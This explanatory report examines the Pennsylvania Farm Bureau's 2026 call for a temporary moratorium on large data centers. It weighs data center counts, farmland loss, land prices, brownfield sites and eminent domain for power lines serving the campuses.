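# The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau's call for a data center moratorium

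## What is the Pennsylvania Farm Bureau, and what is being built in the state?

The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau is the state's largest general farm organization. On 24 September 2026 it published a 23-page paper calling for a "temporary, limited moratorium" on large new data centers. A moratorium is a legal halt on approving or building something, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The bureau wants time to study how data centers affect farmland and rural communities, as Liz Partsch (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania Farm Bureau calls for data center moratorium*. Marcellus Drilling News, a trade publication for the natural gas industry, which sees data centers as customers, disagreed the next day in *PA Farm Bureau Wants a Data Center Pause. We Respectfully Dissent* (2026). It called the bureau "one of the good guys" and put its usual agreement with the bureau at about 99%.

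### The Farm Bureau

The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau is a general farm organization, open to farmers of every kind, whereas a commodity group represents producers of a single product, such as dairy or corn. The Butler Eagle, in *24k-strong farmers' group seeks data center moratorium amid eminent domain worries* (2026), put the bureau's membership at about 24,000. Farmers join through a county farm bureau, where members propose resolutions. If the county's members pass a resolution, it goes to the state organization, where a committee sorts and merges the counties' proposals. County delegates then debate and vote on them at the state annual meeting each November. Those that pass become the policy that the bureau's board and lobbyists work from in Harrisburg, the state capital. The process is slow, but a resolution that becomes policy has normally passed both a county vote and a vote at the state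 meeting.

The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau is the state member organization of the American Farm Bureau Federation, the national body. It sets its own positions on state questions and sends resolutions on national questions to the federation, whose delegates meet each January. The federation's tone on data centers has been milder than a call for a halt. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reported in May that the federation sees both opportunity and risk, since agriculture itself relies on data.

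Andy Bater, who sits on the Pennsylvania bureau's state board and works on AI policy, explained the farmers' interest to the Center for Rural Pennsylvania, a legislative research agency, in July 2026. In *The Land Beneath Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bater wrote that AI is becoming a land-use issue in rural Pennsylvania because it needs land for buildings, transmission lines to serve them and water to cool them. Bater particularly emphasized the transmission lines. A farmer can refuse to sell to a data center developer, but a utility building a power line may be able to use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land, or rights over it, for public use in return for compensation.

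### What a data center is, and what it needs

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run online services. Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) calls data centers "secure warehouse style facilities" in *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development*. Most people use them many times a day without noticing. Keystone Newsroom gives the examples of checking a bank balance, paying by credit card and posting a photo.

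Before 2020, most American data centers drew under 5 megawatts and stood in cities, according to Axios' *Pennsylvania carves out space in data center race* (2025). AI requires larger ones because a model runs on thousands of specialized chips working in parallel, both during weeks or months of training and whenever somebody uses it. One such chip can draw around a kilowatt, about as much as a small space heater running constantly. A site with tens of thousands of these chips needs its own substation and usually more land than a city can offer, so developers have moved out to suburban areas within about 30 miles of major cities.

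The industry calls the largest sites hyperscale. Cleanview's *Data centers in Pennsylvania* (2026), a page from a company that tracks energy projects, uses the term only for campuses that serve the biggest cloud and AI companies and usually draw hundreds of megawatts. A common lower bound is 100 megawatts, though each bill in the legislature has its own definition. A 100-megawatt campus running at full power all year would use about as much electricity as 80,000 average American homes.

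Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 100-megawatt campus that shed all its heat this way would evaporate some 42 kilograms a second, or a little under a million gallons a day. It would have to draw somewhat more than that, because operators flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind. Actual use varies greatly, since some campuses can use outside air in cool weather and others circulate liquid in a closed loop, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for a moratorium, projected in *New Report Makes Case for Data Center Moratorium in PA* (2026) that US data centers would use as much water in 2028 as 18.5 million households. That national total is a poor guide to the effect on one township's wells, which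 depends far more on the cooling design and the source of the water.

The land a campus takes varies nearly as much. One of Amazon's two Pennsylvania sites, in Falls Township, will span 250 acres, according to the Bucks County Beacon. Much larger ones are on the way. Minutes from Pennsylvania DEP describe a handful of projects, three of them hyperscale, that could together disturb 6,000 acres, or something like 1,000 acres apiece. (Disturbance means earthmoving, so it covers roads, basins and graded ground as well as buildings.)

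Part of Amazon's other site, in Salem Township, Luzerne County, is already running. Governor Josh Shapiro announced in June 2025 that Amazon planned to invest at least $20 billion in campuses across the state, and Pennsylvania DEP (2025) named Salem and Falls among the first communities to host them. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the company would spend the money over a decade and had promised thousands of temporary construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. The Salem site is next to the Susquehanna nuclear power plant and has a direct power connection to it, according to Blackridge Research's *Top Upcoming Data Centers in Pennsylvania 2026 Update* (2026). The Falls site gets its power from the public grid and occupies a former US Steel mill, so a campus doesn't have to be built on farmland, although establishing how many are would require proper evidence.

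Cleanview reports that the Salem Township campus has 106 megawatts of capacity online, making it the largest operating data center campus in Pennsylvania. Keystone Newsroom, citing testimony before the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (PUC), reported that the campus uses about as much electricity as Pittsburgh. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because even at full power, 106 megawatts covers fewer than 90,000 average homes, and Pittsburgh has some 300,000 residents plus its hospitals, universities and offices. The comparison probably describes the campus closer to its finished size.

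Pennsylvania appeals to data center developers partly because it is the second-largest energy producer in the country, as WHYY notes in *Data centers explained*, and partly because it exempts data centers' computer equipment from tax. The Shapiro administration projects that the exemption could cost the state $2 billion in revenue by 2031, according to Spotlight PA.

### How much is planned, and how much is real

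Published totals for Pennsylvania run from a couple of dozen to about 300, mostly because people count different things. Cleanview counts individual buildings, groups them into campuses and follows each one from its first public filing, which might be a rezoning request, an air permit or a utility document. Its figures for 11 November 2026 were:

| Status | Buildings | Campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 16 | 13 |
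| Under construction | 9 | 3 |
| Planned | 276 | 43 |
| Total | 301 | 59 |

Construction has not started on more than 90% of these buildings. The nine under construction are on Amazon's two campuses and a third campus, Lancaster AI Hub East, in Lancaster County.

The gap between planned and operating campuses is wider when measured in megawatts. Cleanview lists eight planned campuses of 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. The ten largest operating campuses total about 320 megawatts, including 100 from a cryptocurrency mine. Building only those eight gigawatt-scale campuses would add about 25 times the capacity of the ten largest operating now. All eight are unlikely to be built, because developers often propose more sites than they intend to build, and a proposal costs little until someone has to buy land and order equipment.

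The state's list is looser than Cleanview's. In August 2026, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reported in *Tell us about a Data Center Proposal in your Community* that 100 or more data centers had been proposed. It said the vast majority had neither formally approached the state about permits nor taken meaningful steps toward development. It also said no AI data center was operating yet, although Amazon had 106 megawatts running in Salem Township. The disagreement may be only about labels, since Cleanview doesn't try to sort campuses into AI and non-AI because it says most new ones can do both kinds of work.

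A permit application is a better sign that a developer is serious, since it takes engineering work and money to prepare. DEP counts "about 25" projects in some stage of permitting. Marcellus Drilling News, in *PA DEP's "About 25" Data Centers* (2026), found 27 that had filed by 11 November in the data behind the department's online map. Seven of these would run on natural gas, either from their own generators or from a dedicated power plant. The state lists at least 100 proposals, which suggests that no more than about a quarter have reached the permit stage. There is no clear count of approved projects, because a data center needs many separate approvals from different bodies and may hold some for years while it waits for the rest.

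These numbers are rising quickly. In May 2026 John Ryder, a DEP deputy secretary, told an advisory council that the department had 17 "active" data centers, meaning that developers had submitted permit applications for them, and knew of about 34 other proposals (PA Environment Daily, 2026). The number with applications grew from 17 to 27 in six months, and the wider list roughly doubled between May and August. Some of the growth in the wider list may have come from the state searching more thoroughly, since it was building a public map at the time. The map went online on 18 August and soon drew criticism, as the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported in *New state data center map has critics* (2026).

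Sources disagree even more about Pennsylvania's national rank. The Sun-Gazette's headline ranked the state fourth by number of facilities. It ranks eighth by number of campuses on Cleanview's list. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*, which drew on a commercial directory in February 2026, ranked it eleventh, with 78 data centers operating and 51 planned. Such directories often list small sites and may count several rooms in one building as several data centers, which would explain most of the gap between Pew's 78 operating data centers and Cleanview's 16. The number of large campuses is more relevant to a dispute about farmland and power lines.

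### Who decides what

No single office in Pennsylvania approves or refuses a data center as a whole. Townships, boroughs and cities control zoning, and they address noise, traffic and appearance through land development approvals. DEP issues permits for activities such as earthmoving, discharging cooling water, storing fuel for backup generators and running equipment that pollutes the air. It can refuse an activity that breaks environmental law, but it has no authority to choose a site or to reject a project because neighbors object. The PUC regulates the electric utilities that connect data centers to the grid. PJM runs the power grid and the wholesale electricity market for Pennsylvania, all or part of a dozen other states, and Washington, DC.

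Local governments are the first to regulate data centers, and many have no rules for them yet. The Pennsylvania Data Center Ordinance Tracker (2026) covers all 2,568 municipalities in the state. By 15 November, 416 had adopted a data center ordinance, 529 had proposed one, and 1,343 had none (county rules apply, or may apply, in the rest). Many of these are small rural townships with part-time officials. By August, Shapiro had already made local decisions more consequential with an executive order that directs DEP to wait for local approval before reviewing a data center's permit applications.

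A township can at most try to hold up approvals within its own borders, while the legislature could impose a statewide moratorium. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1359* (2026), introduced by Senators Muth, Comitta and Brown on 4 June, would stop both the development and the permitting of hyperscale data centers across Pennsylvania. Neither a township nor the legislature can stop construction elsewhere on PJM's grid, though. Axios reported that PJM's territory accounts for nearly half of the country's projected data center capacity, with Virginia and Ohio well in the lead, so much of the new demand on Pennsylvania's power system would still arrive during a pause.

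## What pause does the Farm Bureau want, and how did it come to ask for one?

The free public summaries of the Farm Bureau's September paper give little beyond the request for a pause and a study. They omit the paper's title, the size at which a data center counts as large-scale, how long the pause would last, what would end it, and the rules the bureau wants afterwards. Without these details, a "temporary, limited moratorium" could mean anything from a six-month break in approvals for a few giant campuses to a halt of several years.

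### The missing terms

Any plausible size threshold would cover the eight planned campuses that Cleanview lists at 1 gigawatt or more. A threshold of 100 megawatts would also cover smaller campuses, and a much lower one would start to include ordinary commercial data centers.

How the pause treats projects already under way probably matters more than the threshold. Moratoriums often exempt projects that have reached a certain stage, chosen by the drafters. If the pause exempted the 27 data centers that had permit applications on file by November, it would allow the projects most likely to be built and mostly stop proposals that had shown little sign of going ahead. Covering those 27 would make the pause far more effective but would also cost developers who had already paid for engineering work.

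A moratorium can end on a set date or when a condition is met. Partsch said the purpose of the bureau's pause was study, which might mean that it would last until the study was finished. Its length would then depend on who did the study and how quickly, and without a deadline it could last for years. A fixed end date would prevent that, but the pause might end before the study was finished.

The moratorium's wording also matters to farmers who live near a proposed power line. Utilities seek approval for major transmission lines from the PUC, separately from the local and DEP approvals for the data center. Halting a data center campus would weaken the case for a line built to serve it, but the utility could still pursue its application unless the moratorium also covered the line.

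### How the position changed

Bureau members adopted a data center policy in November 2025. In May 2026, the bureau told the York Daily Record that it opposed building data centers on prime farmland, a position that probably reflects what members had voted for. The paper reported the statement in *PA GOP proposal targets farmland sales to data center developers*, an article about a Republican legislator's plan to help township boards that were struggling to write data center ordinances. The legislator said that Pennsylvania needed data centers but should put them in appropriate places, and the bureau's statement is consistent with that view.

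In May the bureau opposed data centers on prime farmland, but by September it was asking for a temporary statewide pause on large projects. A ban on building on the best soils could be permanent, but it would leave developers free to use other land, such as the old steel mill in Falls Township where Amazon is building. A statewide pause would also stop large projects on old industrial sites, though only for a time.

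In June, farmers in Union and Lycoming counties learned that a power line for a data center might cross their land, according to Bater, who visited them within days. On 13 July the bureau held a press conference on one of the farms, near Allenwood. Six farmers spoke against a 230,000-volt line that the utility PPL wants to build to a data center complex planned by the developer PNK Group, according to a report carried by Columbia Gorge News. The farmer who hosted the event argued that PPL could use existing rights-of-way instead. Bater, whose district on the bureau's board includes Lycoming County, promoted Senate Bill 225 there. The bill would make utilities and others with eminent domain powers pay more for what they take.

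The bureau's president, Chris Hoffman, also resigned after nearly four years in the post, following board concerns over staff turnover and an internal review, as Farm and Dairy's *Pennsylvania Farm Bureau president resigns* (2026) reported the same day. Those reported concerns had nothing to do with data centers, but the bureau settled on its most contentious data center position during a summer of upheaval in its leadership.

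### The July hearing

The Center for Rural Pennsylvania took testimony on data centers at Bloomsburg University on 29 July. Its *Public Hearing on Supporting Local Decision-Making for Data Center Development* lists witnesses including the manager of Salem Township, where Amazon's campus is already running, and a county administrator from Virginia. Three people from the Farm Bureau made up the agricultural panel, and they disagreed about a moratorium.

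Emily O'Brien, a government affairs associate at the bureau, gave its official testimony. O'Brien set out priorities on soils, grid costs and tax breaks but did not ask for a moratorium. Barron Shaw, a farmer and president of the York County Farm Bureau, asked for a pause, partly out of concern about electricity costs. Bater said moratoriums were worth discussing.

The witnesses agreed more about location. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *A shared community mindset* (2026) described the mood of the hearing as "not in my backyard," meaning that people accepted that data centers were necessary but wanted them built somewhere else. The bureau's panelists objected to using farmland for data centers or the power lines that serve them.

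Bater's written testimony is the fullest public argument for a pause from anyone on the bureau's board. Bater has spent three years teaching farmers about AI, uses it daily, and believes America has to stay competitive in it. But Bater worries that developers may be "overbuilding too quickly, in the wrong places" before anyone understands how much capacity the country will need in the long term.

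To show the harm such a mistake can do, Bater described Alvira, a rural community near Allenwood. In 1942 the federal government took its homes and farms by eminent domain for a TNT factory, which stopped production well before the end of the war. Nobody restored the community, and much of the land later became federal prison property or state game lands. Some of the families who remember Alvira now face the power line. Bater then added in parentheses that readers would be right to infer that "Andy Bater considers discussion of data center moratoriums worthwhile."

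Alvira is a good argument for checking a forecast before acting on it, because a farming community is very hard to rebuild if the forecast is wrong. It is a weaker argument for halting every large data center, because Alvira's owners were forced to leave. The comparison fits the power line much better, since eminent domain could be used there too. Bater's main proposal was therefore about eminent domain. Senate Bill 225 would compensate owners for lost business goodwill as well as for land. By the time of the hearing, the Senate had passed it unanimously and it was awaiting a House vote.

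Better compensation and a moratorium solve different problems. If utilities had to pay farmers for all the losses a power line causes, they would have a reason to choose less damaging routes, and construction could continue. A pause makes more sense if the problem is that nobody yet knows how many data centers the state needs or how they will affect the places around them. Bater seems to see both problems, but in July the bureau fully backed only the compensation bill.

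### Did the bureau "seek" a moratorium in August?

On 13 August, the Butler Eagle reported in a headline that the farmers' group "seeks" a moratorium, six weeks before the bureau published its paper. The story came from The Center Square, a news service, and opens with Bater holding up a large map of the Gregg Township area while testifying to a state board "on Wednesday".

That was most likely the July hearing. 29 July was a Wednesday, Bater's testimony that day was about the Allenwood area, which includes Gregg Township, and newspapers often print news service stories some time after they first appear. If so, the headline presented Shaw's request and Bater's interest as the position of the whole organization, whose official witness had made no such request. Bater may instead have testified again on 12 August, the day before the story ran, in which case the bureau might have moved toward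 a moratorium earlier than its paper suggests.

The little that is known about the bureau's other work that month weakly supports the first reading. In August, WPXZ reported on a Clarion-Venango Farm Bureau seminar where O'Brien discussed data centers and farmland. The proposal under discussion was again Senate Bill 225, and the station's report doesn't mention a moratorium. The report is only a few sentences long, but a new call for a statewide halt would have been the obvious thing to include.

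The clearest date for the change is therefore 24 September, when the bureau released the paper. County delegates had last met the previous November, so they can't have voted on the paper itself. The board or its staff must have either decided that the 2025 policy allowed them to ask for a pause or adopted a new position between annual meetings. Either would be a normal way for a membership organization to respond to events, but the request has less authority than it would if the delegates had voted for it.

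### The November annual meeting

The delegates had a chance to settle the matter less than eight weeks later. They met in Hershey on 17 November for the bureau's 76th annual meeting and elected four new members to the state board, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Pa. Farm Bureau elects four new members to statewide board* (2026). It is unclear whether they also endorsed the pause.

A resolution in favor of the pause would let the bureau's lobbyists tell legislators in 2027 that farmers from across the state had voted for it. Without one, legislators could fairly ask whether the paper reflects the members or mainly the leadership. Farm bureaus deal with many resolutions at an annual meeting and newspapers report few of them, so the lack of public reports doesn't mean members rejected one. Some counties may also have finished their resolutions before the paper came out.

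### Other farm organizations

The Pennsylvania bureau has gone further than its national federation and the bureaus in Ohio, Indiana and Missouri, at least going by their reported positions. By early June, the Butler Eagle had reported that the American Farm Bureau Federation sees competition with data centers for land, water and energy as a risk, but the federation's reported position doesn't include any halt.

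Ohio's farm bureau comes closest to the Pennsylvania bureau's position. It also wants the state to study data centers, but it hasn't insisted that construction stop while the state does so. Ohio Farm Bureau (2026) told a joint legislative committee on data centers in May that its members wanted answers about the economic effects and an end to any exclusive tax exemptions. It has also testified in favor of studies and called several times for more transparency. Its president, Bill Patterson, said that members understand the need for data centers and the growth they might bring, but want communities to be properly compensated and not left with the costs.

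Indiana's position comes from a recorded vote. On 22 August, 236 delegates of the Indiana Farm Bureau set their policies for 2027, according to AgriNews' *INFB sets 2027 policy priorities* (2026). Katie Nelson, who runs the bureau's public policy work, said leaders knew beforehand that members were concerned about data centers. The delegates chose language on responsible stewardship of local resources, respect for private property rights and safeguards for local water supplies.

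A farm bureau might hesitate over a moratorium partly because of property rights. Farmers may want protection from utilities that take easements across their fields, but also the freedom to sell those fields to the highest bidder. A moratorium could help with the easements while temporarily removing one of the best-paying buyers. Marcellus Drilling News listed private property rights first among the causes on which it normally supports the Pennsylvania bureau. Asking the state to stop a lawful use of land is a departure for an organization with that record.

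The Missouri Farm Bureau's president has argued for balancing economic development with protecting farmland, according to RFD-TV's *Missouri Farm Bureau President*. In a Washington Times article, the president argued that rural people should steer the discussion about data centers, a position that leaves open what outcome they would seek.

The idea of a halt was circulating among farm groups five months before the Pennsylvania bureau took it up. An open letter from farm groups dated 21 April 2026 cites Food & Water Watch's campaign to stop new data centers and two articles on the spread of moratorium proposals. Even so, the bureau's support is more surprising, and probably more useful to the campaign, because legislators are used to hearing it side with landowners and oppose new regulation.

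Three of the 50 state bureaus are too small a sample to show that Pennsylvania's position is unique. The comparison with Ohio suggests that the number of data centers can't explain that position, since Ohio is well ahead of Pennsylvania in projected capacity and its farm bureau has asked for less. The fight at Allenwood is a more likely cause. It involved a specific group of farmers who had not agreed to sell anything, and a member of the Pennsylvania bureau's board visited their fields within days.

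## How much farmland do data centers use?

Data centers have used very little of Pennsylvania's farmland so far. Even if developers built every planned campus on farmland, the campuses would take roughly as much of it as the state already loses in a year. The effects on particular townships, the best soils and land prices could be more serious.

### Why developers want farms

Modern AI data centers need 500 to 800 acres and sometimes more, according to farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois publication on farm economics. The average Pennsylvania farm covers 144 acres, according to the USDA, so a developer could assemble a data center site from four to six neighboring farms of that size. The same acreage in a built-up area might have hundreds of owners, any of whom could refuse to sell.

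Farms are also often cleared and flat, which saves on earthmoving, and some are close to power lines and fiber routes, as the Altoona Mirror noted. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, listed similar factors in Route Fifty's *Power plays* (2026), along with taxes, regulation and skilled labor. Power probably matters most, because a new high-voltage line or gas connection can take years to build. In Salem Township, next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, nearly 100 families sold land to a single developer for an average of $5.5 million each, Food Tank reported. That comes to more than $500 million, so a developer will evidently buy from many owners to get the right location.

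### What the soil classes would rule out

The Farm Bureau wants developers to avoid Class I to III soils and to build first on former industrial sites, known as brownfields. The USDA ranks land from Class I to Class VIII by how much its natural limits restrict farming. Class I land has few limits and suits most crops. Class II needs some care, and Class III has severe limits that narrow the choice of crops or require conservation work, such as planting in strips along a slope. Farmers can cultivate Class IV land only with very careful management, and Classes V to VIII mostly suit pasture, woodland or wildlife.

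Drawing the line at Class III would protect a lot of land. In May, the bureau opposed building on prime farmland. If it meant the USDA category of that name, which is separate from the soil classes but falls mostly within Classes I and II, its soil rule goes further than its May position.

The rule would also exclude most of the farmland that is easy to build on, since the rest tends to be steeper, wetter or stonier. Developers would have to pay for more earthmoving, find a brownfield or clear woodland. Woodland is already under some pressure. Spotlight PA (2026) counted roughly two dozen data centers proposed in and around the Pocono Mountains, including one near forest along the Lehigh River. Protecting only farm soils could push more projects into woodland.

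A site of several hundred acres usually contains several classes of soil, so a workable rule also needs a limit on how much of the site can be good soil. A pending House bill would set that limit at half.

### How much farmland Pennsylvania is losing anyway

USDA's census of agriculture, taken every five years, counted 7,058,325 acres of Pennsylvania land in farms in 2022. That was about 220,000 acres, or 3%, less than in 2017 (Walters, 2026, *Pa. GOP proposal would block farmers from selling land to data centers*). The average loss was therefore 44,000 acres a year.

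Pennsylvania lost farmland nearly twice as fast from 2012 to 2017 as it did in the following five years. The County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania's Farmland Preservation* (2026) gives 7.70 million acres for 2012 and 7.28 million for 2017, a drop of about 420,000. Data centers can't have caused much of the loss in either period, because the large AI campuses had barely begun to arrive by 2022. Only 13 data center campuses of any kind are operating in the state now.

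The causes of the losses are harder to identify because the census totals don't show what became of the land. USDA defines a farm as any place that sold, or normally would have sold, at least $1,000 of agricultural products during the census year. Land can therefore drop out of the count when its owner retires and stops selling anything, even if nobody builds on it. Some of the lost farmland certainly went to houses, warehouses and roads. Munch's *Ground Shift*, an analysis for the American Farm Bureau Federation, reports that developed land nationwide has grown by nearly 48 million acres since 1982.

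Pennsylvania had about 4,000 fewer farms in 2022 than in 2017, and a regional official at USDA's statistics service attributed most of the decrease to the loss of farms of 50 to 179 acres (USDA, 2024). If those farms averaged 100 acres, they covered close to 400,000 acres, well above the 220,000 acres that left farming. Neighbors probably took over much of the land and kept farming it, which would fit with the 5% rise in average farm size. Mid-size farms therefore seem to have been under pressure at least partly because it was hard to make a living from them, which a pause on data centers would not change.

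### How much data centers could add

On 9 November, Cleanview listed 42 planned campuses and three under construction. At 500 to 800 acres each, those 45 campuses would occupy 22,500 to 36,000 acres. The table compares that with a lower case, in which developers build only the 27 projects that Marcellus Drilling News found in the state's permit data, and a higher case, in which they build 100 of the proposals on the state's list. Every row assumes the whole site is farmland.

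| What developers build | Acres used | Years of loss at the 2017–2022 rate | Share of the state's farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 projects with permit applications | 13,500–21,600 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.3% |
| 45 planned or unfinished campuses | 22,500–36,000 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.3–0.5% |
| 100 proposals | 50,000–80,000 | 1.1–1.8 | 0.7–1.1% |

If construction took five years, the same as the gap between censuses, the 27 projects would use land equal to 6% to 10% of the recent farmland loss. The 45 campuses would use 10% to 16%, and the 100 proposals would use 23% to 36%, though most of the proposals may never be built.

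The estimate of acreage per campus could be too low. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives 410 acres for a proposal in South Whitehall Township, Lehigh County, but up to 1,700 for Amazon's campus in Luzerne County. The few projects described in the state's minutes average about 1,000 acres. At that size, the 45 campuses would take 45,000 acres, slightly more than one year's loss.

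The assumption that every site is farmland errs in the other direction, probably by more. Amazon's Falls Township campus is on an old steel mill site, and other proposals are on former mines or in forest. Some of the farmland might also have been sold to another developer. In York County, a farmer named Rexroth, who works about 5,400 acres, said that a possible data center site in Conewago Township was not prime farmland and barely broke even on corn, wheat and soybeans. The Keystone reported that when Rexroth bought the property 17 years ago, there was already a plan to build 540 homes on it. An owner who hopes to sell has a reason to understate the land's value for farming, but the housing plan suggests that refusing the data center might not keep the land in farming.

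These totals make farmland loss a weak argument for stopping every large data center in the state, but they are much less useful for judging the effect on any one place. A single 1,000-acre campus would cover about 8% of a township of 20 square miles (12,800 acres). If that campus took the best fields, nearby farmers could lose land they rent, and the local feed mill or equipment dealer could lose customers it needs. A rule about where data centers may be built would address this more directly than a moratorium would.

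### Land prices

Data centers could affect many more farms through land prices than through construction. In Pennsylvania's best-known case, developers offered 86-year-old Mervin Raudabaugh $60,000 an acre for 261 acres, or about $15.7 million (Ma, 2026, *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*). He refused and sold the development rights to a preservation trust for less than $2 million.

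Pennsylvania farmland averages about $8,000 an acre, including buildings, so the offer of $60,000 an acre was seven or eight times the average. USDA's totals for 2022 imply net cash farm income of about $460 an acre, up 46% in five years. At that rate, a farmer would need about 130 years to earn $60,000 from an average acre.

Public money can't match such offers either. The Shapiro administration has spent nearly $164 million to preserve 46,178 acres, according to the Altoona Mirror, or about $3,550 an acre. That buys only the development rights, so the farmer keeps the land. But few owners with a data center offer will do what Raudabaugh did, because they would have to give up far more money than the state pays.

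Farmland prices can rise even if nothing is built. The Altoona Mirror reported that land near possible data center sites can gain speculative value, which raises purchase prices and rents. Farms may be offered to developers long before the neighbors hear of it, as WPXI's *They sell land for data centers. Neighbors have no idea* (2026) reported of a turkey farm in Derry. Tenant farmers are especially exposed. Landlords who don't farm control 79% of the farmland rented out nationally, by Munch's figures, and a landlord hoping for an offer from a developer has good reason to grant only short leases.

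Sellers can also push up land prices in places where nobody plans to build a data center. Under Section 1031 of the federal tax code, a person who sells land held for business or investment can postpone the capital gains tax by buying other real estate. The seller has 45 days to identify the replacement property and 180 days to complete the purchase. Raudabaugh's $15.7 million would have bought nearly 2,000 acres at the state's average price. A seller facing those deadlines and a tax bill in the millions may not bargain very hard.

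Nobody appears to have measured this effect in Pennsylvania, but a rough calculation suggests it could be large. Suppose developers bought 30,000 acres of farmland over five years at $60,000 an acre, and the sellers put a quarter of the money into other Pennsylvania farms at average prices. The sellers would buy more than 11,000 acres a year, nearly twice the 6,000 acres a year going to data centers. That land would stay in farming, but other farmers would have to outbid the sellers for it or rent it from them. The real figure could be far lower, since $60,000 may be an unusually high price and sellers can instead buy apartment buildings or land in other states.

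People trying to start a farm are the least able to absorb higher land prices. Jeff Tkach, who runs the Rodale Institute, an organic farming research and training center near Allentown, told Food Tank that beginning farmers already struggle to find land after their training, and that data centers and warehouses are making it harder. At $8,000 an acre, the average 144-acre farm costs about $1.15 million, or 17 years of the average farm's net cash income. Before data centers were much of a factor, the average age of Pennsylvania's farmers rose from 54.8 in 2017 to 55.4 in 2022, the Lewistown Sentinel (2024) reported.

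### Can the land go back to farming?

Farm groups argue that farmland is effectively gone once somebody builds on it. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* says that land converted to industrial use "is rarely returned to production." Munch likewise considers built-over land far less likely to return than land that has moved between crops and pasture. Both analyses come from the farm bureau movement, so they aren't independent evidence, but the claim is plausible.

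Construction crews strip the topsoil and compact the ground beneath it. They can put topsoil back, as mining companies do when they reclaim a site, but yields may take years to recover. Money is probably the bigger obstacle to farming the land again, because a site with a substation and fiber connections is worth much more to another industrial buyer than to a farmer, who would also have to pay to break up the foundations.

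Farming never returned to Alvira after the wartime factory closed, as Bater told the July hearing. Government ownership explains much of that, so the case is weaker evidence about soil than it might seem. The conversion of farmland to data centers seems very unlikely to be reversed, though "irreversible" is a bit too strong.

Data center construction starts damaging farmland when earthmoving begins. Until then, a farmer can keep planting a field even if a developer has bought it or the township has rezoned it, and most of Pennsylvania's proposals haven't gone past that stage. A moratorium imposed now could therefore still protect the soil on those sites, as could a permanent rule on soil protection if the legislature gave an agency the power to enforce it before grading starts.

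### Are brownfields a good alternative?

Project Hummingbird, in Greene County, is close to what the bureau has in mind. International Electric Power, a Pittsburgh company, wants to put a data center and 910 megawatts of gas turbines on 1,400 acres of the former Robena coal mine. Underground mining there ended in 1983 and coal processing in 2007, but piles of coal waste remain. Jared Edgreen, chairman of the county commissioners, says some of the waste is leaching into the Monongahela River. He told Farm and Dairy that a cleanup would cost millions of dollars that the county doesn't have. The developer would have to clean the site to state and federal standards, and the county planning commission approved the cleanup, the project's first phase, in December 2025.

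The project would spare farmland, repair some old damage, and bring 150 to 200 permanent data center jobs to a county that has been losing people for decades. But when Farm and Dairy reported on it, the company had not found an investor to build and run the data center, so the site's appeal to the industry was unproven.

The 28 houses of Alicia, the old company village beside the mine, would be close to the data center. Kimberly Barton, who lives there, expects the turbines to stand a few hundred feet from her home. The company says noise at the data center's fence will be 55 decibels around the clock, about the level of normal speech. Edgreen points out that residents once lived with a far louder mine. Tom Barton, who remembers the mine, prayed for it to close and can now hear coyotes in the woods. Most of the homeowners hope the company will buy them out if the project goes ahead.

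Fifty-five decibels is modest for a daytime conversation but less so for a constant sound. US agencies often average noise over a full day after adding 10 decibels to the night hours, when people are trying to sleep. On that scale, a constant 55 becomes about 61, which is above the Environmental Protection Agency's long-standing guideline of 55 for homes. Houses set well back from the fence might still meet the guideline because noise fades with distance. An average also doesn't capture how unpredictable the noise can be. Neighbors of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, found it especially stressful not to know when the noise would come and go, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Backup diesel generators have also drawn noise complaints because some operators run them more often than they used to, Spotlight PA (2025) reported.

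Reactions at other old industrial sites vary. In Homer City, where developers plan a data center at a former coal power plant, a resident whose father had worked there told The Allegheny Front that it was "refreshing" to see the site revived. In Springdale, the owners of another former coal plant promised to beat industrial noise standards and bring in more than $2 million a year in taxes, according to Axios' *Pa. data center development powering through rising concerns* (2025). Some residents there thought the coal plant had been worse, while others objected that this was a poor standard. Residents of Lancaster have opposed the conversion of two former printing plants, as Smith reported. In Archbald, near Scranton, people fear that old mining land could collapse into empty mine shafts, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

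Brownfields can also border farms. *Divided by data centers* (Partsch, 2026) reports that farmers were among those warning of constant noise and pollution from a proposed brownfield data center. Building on brownfields first would keep data centers off the best soil, but some of the bureau's members could still end up living beside one or farming under the power line that serves it.

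## Can power lines for data centers be forced across preserved farms?

Yes. A utility with the power of eminent domain can run a line across a preserved farm, even though the farm's owner has permanently given up the right to develop it and later buyers are bound by the same restriction. Public pressure can move a line, as it did near Allenwood, where PPL's preferred route, announced in October 2026, avoids the preserved farms.

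### What a preservation easement covers

Pennsylvania's state and county governments preserve a farm by buying an agricultural conservation easement, a permanent restriction on how anyone can use the land. The farmer can still work the farm, sell it or leave it to heirs, but no owner can build a housing estate, warehouse or data center on it. These easements covered more than 650,000 acres as of 2025, about 9% of the state's farmland.

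An easement can restrict a landowner more than it restricts a utility. Terry Snoddy, who owns a preserved farm near Allenwood, said at the Farm Bureau's July press conference that his deed bars him from building a commercial solar facility on land that PPL might cross with a power line, Columbia Gorge News reported.

Pennsylvania's Agricultural Area Security Law lets the owner of a preserved farm grant a right-of-way for an electric line, so a power line doesn't count as forbidden development. The law also requires many public bodies to get a state board's approval before using eminent domain to take farmland in a designated agricultural area, but it exempts utility lines that the Public Utility Commission has reviewed and approved.

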